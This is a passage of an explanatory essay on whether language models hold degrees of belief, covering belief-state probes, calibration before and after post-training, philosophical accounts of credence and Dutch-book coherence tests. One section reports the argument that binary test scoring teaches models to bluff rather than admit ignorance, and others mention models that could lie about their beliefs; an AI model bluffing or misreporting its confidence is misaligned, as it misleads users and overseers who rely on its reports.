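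For processes like this, there is an exact rule for how a perfect predictor would revise its probabilities. Let $b_i$ be the probability that the process is in hidden state $i$, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ produces the token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the new probability of state $j$ is

$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

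The set of these probabilities is called a belief state. The term comes from the mathematics of prediction and means only the posterior distribution over hidden states, so using it leaves open whether a belief state is a belief in the ordinary sense.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on the output of two hidden processes and looked for the belief states in the activations. One process had three hidden states, so every belief state was a point in a triangle. The theory predicted that these points would form a fractal, and a linear probe applied to the 64 activations at the last layer recovered it. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe no longer recovered the fractal, so fitting the probe had not by itself created the pattern.

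The other process generated two random binary digits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched the distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2$ = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its prediction of the next token. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

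This result was not guaranteed. A transformer can look back over the whole text at every step, so it could drop a distinction and recompute it later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is much less clear about transformers than about networks that carry everything forward in one running memory. They did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions, and their processes, which had at most five hidden states and three tokens, were far simpler than English.

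Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, took the experiment closer to ordinary language. Gemma 2 generated about 100 million tokens while activation steering pushed it at every token in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then changed to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new network with 110 million parameters on this text alone and compared it with an ideal observer that knew the whole set-up. A probe on the new network identified the active direction 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. It matched the observer's full set of probabilities only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.49). A control network, whose training text jumped between the eight directions at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the tracking therefore came from recognizing the style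 of the last few words, and only a small part from learning how the hidden variable moves.

Full-size models never train on such processes, but they can learn them from a long prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families 20,000-letter sequences such as "F Q V F" from 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of processes, the activations gave a better estimate of the belief state than the true next-letter probabilities could have.

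Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use these representations. They changed the activations at the last ten letters to match a different belief state, and the models' predictions moved towards what that state implied. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because a probe can detect information that does not affect the model's output. However, the next-letter probabilities are a component of the belief state, so the change to that component may be what shifted the predictions. For three of the four families, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with no long-range structure, which suggests that part of the high $R^2$ does not depend on the models tracking such structure. The models are also small by current standards, with at most nine billion parameters, and the results were weaker for the smallest.

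In a simpler set-up, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model a list of a thousand random numbers centred on 300 and then switched the centre to 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model's activations showed the same temporary widening. A person who noticed the change would probably also be less sure of the pattern for a while. Whether models revise their probabilities by the *right* amount is a separate question.

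These experiments show that a network trained to predict tokens can contain probabilities for things other than tokens, which is a real problem for the surface-statistics claim. It is less clear whether a language model contains such probabilities for the weather in Manchester. The experimenters could calculate the correct posterior because they knew the hidden process, but nobody can calculate the correct probability of rain given everything on the internet. Also, a model that is good at predicting what people say about the weather would track whatever best predicts their words. For the octopus on the telegraph cable, that might be the storm itself or only the friend's opinion of it.

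### From tokens to answers

If pretraining gives a model estimates of matters of fact, they should show up when people ask it questions. The first large study of this was *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave base models with up to 52 billion parameters a wide range of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the models assigned to each answer letter. The largest models were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed the options with letters, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

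However, a model can choose among listed options just by comparing them, while a credence is about a single proposition. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model was biased against choosing that option. The models did better when asked whether one proposed answer was true or false. On this task, the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. It could also judge its own answers, though this was harder, and it needed examples in the prompt to be well calibrated.

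Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the predictions separated what the largest model could answer from what it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. The same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on a story-completion task. The predictor might simply have learned which questions are hard for everybody, so the researchers compared two equally capable models with different training texts. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

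These results did not explain why training on tokens should produce calibrated *answers*. In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a mechanism that extends the argument about the log loss. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a base model's sampled answers share one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by moving some probability from all the wordings of that answer to the alternatives. The average loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 per question if the relative probabilities of the wordings stayed the same. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfectly calibrated meanings exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining has already made any correction that is easy for the network to learn.

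A correction of this sort is easy only if the model has some estimate, before it starts its answer, of how its possible answers divide among different meanings. The model produces its answer one token at a time, so to lower the probability of every "Paris" answer it must adjust the first token, before the wording is fixed as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence. The estimate need not identify the correct meaning.

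The condition leads to predictions that could have failed. Base models should be calibrated about the meanings of their answers when they answer directly, however those answers are worded. This calibration should no longer be guaranteed after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that makes highly rewarded responses more probable, because the training no longer minimizes the log loss. It should also not be guaranteed when models reason step by step, since a model that hasn't yet worked through a hard problem can't predict its final answer.

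Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. As predicted, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in single words or full sentences, and the smallest models did about as well as the largest. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On the easier set of problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples. The researchers also trained small add-ons for five Qwen models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. When an add-on predicted this accurately, the model tended to be well calibrated, as the theory requires.

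This is the best available evidence that predicting tokens leads to calibration about facts. But the mechanism works only for questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on a test such as TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, because the usual continuation there is often false. Parts of the argument are also unproven, including the assumption that pretraining makes every easy correction. Finally, the mechanism requires an estimate of what the model will say, which happens to be a good guide to what is true when a base model answers familiar kinds of questions.

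### What post-training changes

Most people never use a base model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included two charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The charts show that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

Later studies have compared calibration between stages of post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on good responses, still uses the log loss as its penalty. Later stages use other penalties, whether they train the model on pairs of responses to favour the one people preferred (direct preference optimization) or use reinforcement learning on checked answers. In one Mistral family, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the version trained on preferences was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were better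 calibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise reports much better calibration after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning raised accuracy more. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on checked mathematics answers increased the calibration error of Qwen3 8B from 0.312 to 0.362 on competition problems.

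The damage begins before training with log loss ends. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors at each stage and found that the model's probabilities were already becoming more extreme during supervised fine-tuning. For one Llama-based model, the final version made 852 confident errors, or 3.83% of the total. That was 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% more than after preference training.

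*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models and found that post-training improved both calibration and discrimination, at every size and with all three methods of measuring confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, had found much worse calibration after post-training in the same family. The post-trained models were still worse when the researchers asked for confidence explicitly, in three ways, with or without the chat format. The conflict is unresolved, but it shows that the effect depends on the test, and most of the evidence suggests that post-training harms calibration.

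Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model faces many two-answer questions that look alike to it, and answer A is right in 70% of them. If training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the model earns 0.58 points per question on average by saying A 70% of the time and 0.70 by always saying A, the same numbers as in the example of the exaggerating forecaster. This reward is not a proper scoring rule for the model's output probabilities, and it pushes them towards 0 and 1 even when the evidence still supports 70%.

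Kalai and colleagues apply a similar argument to the choice between answering and declining. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making, so a model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing someone's birthday raises its expected score by naming a date. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests teach them to bluff, much as pupils learn from school exams to fill in every blank. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that training improves what developers measure, and that they seldom measure calibration.

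Developers have good reasons to modify base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated base model must state some falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it can't work them out from the text. A model can avoid these errors by admitting ignorance, but the scoring has to make that worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$, give one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should decline.

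The argument explains overconfident behaviour, but it assumes that the test-taker has beliefs about which answer is correct, so it can't be used to show that models have beliefs. It does show why a post-trained model's output probabilities are poor evidence that the model lacks them. A pupil who writes "1547" on an exam without hesitation may be only 40% sure of the date. Likewise, a model rewarded for correct answers may give the same answer every time even if it is unsure.

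If so, some trace of the earlier probabilities should survive post-training, and several results suggest that it does. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained on human ratings looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of a much smaller base model, Gemma 3 12B, to rescale that of GPT-4o, which cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 0.21 to 0.07. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified directions in the activations of base models that correlate with stated confidence. Adding these directions to the activations of the post-trained versions raised or lowered their stated confidence in all three model families tested. Post-training had therefore not erased the directions,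 but this does not show that a model sets its stated confidence according to what it has learned.

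## The view that belief must be defined before it can be measured

People who think language models have degrees of belief and people who think the models only predict words could agree about the result of every experiment so far. Both can accept that base models are fairly well calibrated on exam questions and that small networks keep track of hidden processes, and still disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, blame such disputes partly on assumptions about meaning and mind that people rarely state but that determine which evidence they treat as relevant.

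Some philosophers conclude that neither side can yet affirm its view. Keeling and Street, both at Google, took this position in 2024. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally, and that models may plausibly have degrees of belief, although the evidence at the time was inconclusive. They also argue that the usual methods of measuring degrees of belief may not track them. If they don't, most published figures for models' confidence could be false even if models do have degrees of belief.

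### What researchers mean by "confidence"

The sentence "the model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" might be shorthand for a token probability. But a token probability is about which token comes next, while researchers attribute to models confidence about films, history and medicine. The sentence might also mean only that engineers have extracted a number that helps users judge when an answer may be wrong. That number would have to be calibrated, but it wouldn't matter what in the model it reflected. Keeling and Street reply that this does matter to many researchers, because they want models to be honest. Some of these researchers warn that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Their warning makes sense only if a model's confidence is something other than the numbers it produces.

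The word "credence" has two readings. On the mentalist reading, a credence is a real state that combines with a person's desires to cause her actions. For example, a credence of 0.8 in rain is something in her head that leads her to pick up an umbrella. On the behaviourist reading, a credence is a number that an observer works out from her choices, such as the most she would pay for a bet on rain, and it need not correspond to anything in her head.

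The behaviourist method goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that it works for anyone whose preferences obey certain rules. One rule is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, says roughly that if she would choose A over B whether she knew it would rain or knew it wouldn't, she should also choose A over B when she doesn't know. If her preferences obey the rules, there is exactly one set of credences, and essentially one scale of values, on which all her choices maximize expected value.

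Keeling and Street think that researchers have the mentalist reading in mind. Researchers usually collect stated percentages and repeated answers as evidence, not consistent choices. They also say that a model's confidence gives insight into its processing, and a number calculated from the model's choices could not provide that insight.

A mentalist need not require a brain. Functionalists hold that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, so the same state could exist in neurons or on computer chips. Someone can accept this for credences and reject it for feelings, as Keeling and Street point out, so a model with credences would not have to be conscious. (People presumably keep most of their credences during dreamless sleep.)

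Philosophers disagree about what credences are, even in people. Lennertz (2025) defends the view that a credence of 0.5 that a package has arrived is a belief that its arrival is 50% probable. Others distinguish the strength of a belief from a belief about probability. On Lennertz's view, a model with a credence about rain would have to represent the probability of rain as part of what it believes, which is more demanding than having a state that varies in strength.

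### Is there anything to measure?

A model's statement that it is 75% sure is weak evidence that it has degrees of belief, because it learned in training to imitate people who talk that way. Keeling and Street find it more promising to ask what best explains a model's abilities. Some models can move around a simulated environment using text commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of belief about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language, and Keeling and Street don't think anyone has ruled out the second explanation.

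They give more weight to probes that can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. But such a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences. And a state that marks sentences as true or false need not come in degrees, as a credence must. The experiments on belief states partly answer the last objection, because the activations in those experiments encoded whole probability distributions, though only for artificial sequences.

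### Why the usual methods may fail

When a chatbot writes "75%", a program has picked those tokens at random, and on another run it might have picked "90%". A single report therefore matches the model's degree of belief, if it has one, only by luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a hundred times and seeing where the reports cluster.

The temperature and sampling settings that the user chooses still affect where the samples cluster. Keeling and Street therefore suggest setting the temperature to 1 and sampling from all the tokens, not just the most probable ones.

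This removes the distortion, but they say there is still no positive reason to think that the spread of a model's answers reflects its credences. The worry is serious because the two can differ in people. Someone who is 70% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra says "Canberra" every time she is asked, not seven times out of ten. Nakkiran and colleagues' later account of calibration explains why a base model's answers might vary in proportion to its chances of being right, but it doesn't show that a credence produces the variation.

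### A credence defined by yes and no

As the Canberra example showed, output probabilities belong to strings of tokens, while credences belong to propositions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition to connect them, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. One asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". One does the same for all the ways of disagreeing. The model's credence in *p* is then

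$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of assent and $ds(p)$ the total probability of dissent. Suppose a model, asked whether it will rain in Manchester tomorrow, assents with a probability of 0.48 and dissents with a probability of 0.12. The remaining 0.40 goes to replies such as "I can't predict the weather". Its credence in rain is 0.48/0.60, or 0.80. The division prevents a model that often refuses to answer from seeming to doubt everything.

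Keeling and Street considered the same formula and rejected it. It ignores replies such as "triangle" because they express no attitude to the question, but it also ignores "probably" and "unlikely", which do. Suppose a model is asked whether it will rain, and the probabilities of its replies are 0.90 for "probably not", 0.06 for "yes" and 0.04 for "no". The formula gives the model a credence of 0.60 in rain, although its reply would nearly always be "probably not". Including such words doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

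Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave statements such as "I am certain" out of their measure of credence so that they can test whether a model's credence is high enough to justify such statements. If the statements counted towards the credence, the two could not be compared independently. This is a good reason to leave them out of a measurement, but it doesn't make the resulting number an adequate definition of what the model believes.

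Models can also give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, as with "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Keeling and Street see no principled reason to prefer one wording. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting questions in yes-or-no form significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some current models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

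A model that tends to answer "no" might get a credence of 0.3 in rain and also 0.3 in no rain. Hofweber and colleagues accept such results, because they think credences that don't add up to 1 count against the model's rationality, not against the definition. But the mismatch may come from how the model is questioned. Earlier researchers estimated this kind of bias by giving a model an input with no content, then divided it out, which made the model's answers considerably more accurate. A bias that can be removed this way was hardly part of what the model believed about rain.

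Hofweber and colleagues also concede that the formula captures only "revealed" belief, so it would give wrong results for a model that had learned to lie. The formula is a reasonable experimental method if the researcher varies the wording and corrects for bias.

### Beliefs are supposed to be true

Hofweber and colleagues don't think that every model to which the formula applies has beliefs. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Truth is the standard for beliefs, but other representations can have other standards. If a person falsely imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant, her imagining isn't defective just because it is false, whereas a false belief that she is the head chef would be.

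They argue that every internal state in a base model has the function of helping to predict text. A false picture of the world would fulfill that function if it made prediction easier, so a base model has no beliefs, however accurate its picture is. Post-training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because the model's states then acquire the function of being true. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or training text that developers chose for its truth, could have a similar effect.

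The same argument implies that only some models ought to be coherent. Base models, like toasters, aren't irrational, because no rules of rationality apply to them. They are supposed to learn from text full of contradictions, and a demand for coherence would conflict with that task. To argue that a model that aims at truth ought to be coherent, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a result by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between its credences and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

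| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The credences in the second row are closer to the truth whatever the weather is. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever happens. This gives a model a reason to be coherent if it aims at truth, but not if it aims only at predicting text.

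The distinction fits poorly with the evidence on calibration. Base models' probabilities usually match the truth better than those of post-trained models, yet on this account only post-trained models can have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues can answer that a state may perform its function badly and still have that function, as a broken thermometer is still supposed to show the temperature. But they admit that human raters reward what the raters *believe* to be true, and they leave open exactly what it takes for a state to have truth as its standard. Contradictory answers from a post-trained model are also hard to interpret, because they may show either that it falls short of the standard of truth or that it learned its contradictory training text well.

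### Credences in a model's choices

A behaviourist can ignore the purpose of internal states and look at what models choose. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubted that this would work. One can offer a model a bet, but it can't receive the winnings, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that choices can still be informative. In an essay on the psychology of language models, he argues that it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough. A system has no beliefs if its response in one situation indicates nothing about its response in another. Predictability isn't enough, since many predictable things have no beliefs. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Wilder asks whether one can predict the system by treating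 it as a roughly rational agent. Some standard of rationality is necessary because any behaviour fits some set of beliefs and desires, however bizarre.

Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) turned this into two tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave four models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a disease, and separately asked for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to give. One test checks whether the stated probability includes all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill, as it should if it is the belief behind the diagnosis. If a model gives two groups of patients the same 40% probability but diagnoses the disease mainly in the group that really has it, the model has information that the 40% leaves out. All four models failed this test on all four medical tasks, though the failures were small for the stronger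 models. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, compared with 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

The other test was whether higher stated probabilities go with choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. The models clearly passed in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and task, and clearly failed in one. Yamin and colleagues stress that passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, since a good enough liar could also pass. It would only mean that the data fit a roughly rational agent who holds that belief.

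In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) do not treat any single answer as a model's belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected three probability judgements and 13 decisions. Many of the decisions posed the same problem in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 33%, told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points or lost one. A rational agent who cares only about the average result would use the same probability threshold in all three versions.

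They then estimated one hidden number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability when the problem was posed as a bet. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the other responses combined. Verbal confidence is therefore more informative than Keeling and Street's objections would suggest, at least on questions of this kind.

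These results are good evidence that the strongest models have credences in the behaviourist sense. They don't settle the mentalist question, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models believe anything. They also had two models reason about each case several times and give a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case depended on the reasoning that came before, so it may be a mistake to look for a single credence that belongs to the model, since a credence may belong partly to a particular conversation.

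### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Physicists built useful thermometers before they agreed on what heat was, so researchers can start measuring belief before they finish defining it. They still need a way to judge whether a state they find inside a model, for example with a probe, is a promising candidate for a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein offer four standards for this, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

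Accuracy requires the state to mostly match the truth on subjects the model ought to know about. A state that was just as strong for "Penguins can fly" as for "Paris is in France" would fail. But many states could pass without being beliefs. For example, a state that tracks what most Westerners believe would also be right about penguins and Paris.

Coherence means that the state respects logic and probability and does not depend on wording. A state that was strong for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would not be coherent, perhaps because it only reflects how often the two names occur together. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier experiments showed that some well-known probes failed on negated sentences.

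Uniformity means that the same state should separate true from false statements on every subject. A state that did this for statements about numbers but not about cities would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers could not use what they learned about one subject to find the model's beliefs about another.

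The last standard, use, is that the model should rely on the state to produce its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher alters the activations so that the state marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model relies on the state, it might now recommend the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state fails this standard, however accurate it was.

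Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used probes to test language models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering their activations reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. The probes worked across subjects when trained on varied data. This is stronger evidence than Keeling and Street had in 2024, but a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones is not necessarily a *degree* of belief.

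The standards also correspond to questions on which the three positions disagree. Checking whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability tests coherence. Searching for a confidence signal inside the model, separate from word likelihood, tests accuracy and uniformity, because such a signal should distinguish right answers from wrong ones on more than one subject. Experiments that let models decline to answer test use. Checking whether "probably" matches a model's confidence also tests use, since a belief about rain should influence what the model says about rain as well as what it does.

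Whether the probabilities are about the world or about text depends partly on accuracy, and the most informative cases are those where the truth differs from what people usually write. It also depends on grounding, which Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set aside. If people mostly say what is true, a state could do well on all four of their standards while tracking only what people tend to say.

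## Do the models' probabilities obey the rules of probability?

Credences of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will stay dry are inconsistent whatever the weather turns out to be, because they should add up to 1. Researchers can therefore test coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief, even on questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Rules and bets

Most tests use three rules. For any events $A$ and $B$,

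$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A)$$

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The second rule means that rain with wind can't be more probable than rain. The last two rules together imply that "rain or wind" is at least as probable as rain.

One reason to follow the rules of probability is that breaking them can guarantee a loss when betting. Suppose someone has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in a dry day, and bets at matching prices. She pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.10 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences is safe from Dutch books if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes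 using the size of the best Dutch book to measure how badly a language model's probabilities contradict each other.

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. As Andrews and Sarkar (2026) note in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Passing a few tests also doesn't guarantee overall coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities can be consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole. For example, a model might be certain that it will rain in exactly one of Leeds and York, exactly one of York and Hull, and exactly one of Hull and Leeds. Any two of these predictions can be true together, but all three cannot.

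### Early models and human errors

The first well-known test of this kind on chatbots is now mainly of historical interest. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half concerned politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of each without the other, and of at least one. They then combined the answers into eight sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. Two of these are

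$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

The sums were often not zero, and the deviation depended on how many more plus terms than minus terms a sum had. People make the same errors. When a sum has two terms of each sign, like $Z_1$, the average computed from people's answers is about zero. The average is above zero for sums with one extra plus term, like $Z_3$, and about twice as high for sums with two extra. Larger models deviated less than smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

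Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a theory of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler, may explain the pattern. It assumes that a person has a coherent probability $\theta$ for an event but can only estimate it from $N$ mental samples, which she combines with a general expectation that probabilities lie near the middle. Her average answer is then

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

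where $\beta$ is the strength of that expectation. With eight samples and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$, so every answer contains an extra 0.1. The extras cancel in $Z_1$, but one is left over in $Z_3$.

On this theory, a model's incoherent answers come from coherent underlying probabilities. But as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, a system that answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern with larger deviations, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that a model has coherent probabilities.

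### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Newer models do much better. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that psychologists had given to Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant made 78 judgments about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states, alone or in combination. For each of 553 participants, the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and home state who did not yet know the result. GPT-5 could see only its last seven answers, a limit meant to resemble human memory.

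The main measures were two well-known errors. The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" more probable than A or than B, and the disjunction fallacy is judging "A or B" less probable than A or than B. Either error is called a double fallacy when the comparison is wrong for both A and B.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
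| "Or" judgments with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of these that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error when two opposite outcomes should add up to 1 | 0.25 | 0.00004 |
| Average error when four combined outcomes should add up to 1 | 1.25 | 0.001 |

GPT-5 committed even fewer fallacies when the researchers asked about the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates, so knowledge of the real result does not explain its advantage.

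The near-perfect sums are weaker evidence of coherence than they seem. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 estimated Trump's chances in Ohio, any earlier answer about Biden's chances there was still visible. GPT-5 could make the two add up by subtracting that answer from 100%.

GPT-5's conjunction and disjunction fallacies were also almost perfectly correlated across the simulated participants (0.97, against 0.03 for people). Imannezhad and colleagues see a similarity to models of judgment that use the mathematics of quantum theory, though they warn that the correlation may result from the low error rates. It could also arise if GPT-5 applies the addition rule to its own estimates. Suppose it gives one win a probability of 0.30, another 0.60, and both together 0.35, which exceeds 0.30 and is therefore a conjunction fallacy. If it then calculates the probability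 of at least one win by the addition rule, it gets 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.55. This is below 0.60, so it is a disjunction fallacy, and both errors are 0.05.

### One conversation or many

Models are much less coherent when they cannot see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of events, such as a Spider-Man film scoring at least 95% on a review site. When they asked related questions in separate chats, for almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book. When they asked the questions in the same chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

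Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a stock's next-day return. They asked about 14 related events in separate sessions and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In one bad case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a small fall a probability of 0.40, a small rise 0.38, and "a small fall or a small rise" 0.82. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

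In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended strongly on the prompt. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence. Adding irrelevant notes to the prompt increased it, by about tenfold in the worst cases, and even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence.

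Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that would keep their answers consistent from one chat to the next. That seems right, and it makes coherence within a chat limited evidence that a model has degrees of belief. Even a pupil who has never heard of Missouri can work out that if Biden's chance of winning there is 8%, Trump's is 92%.

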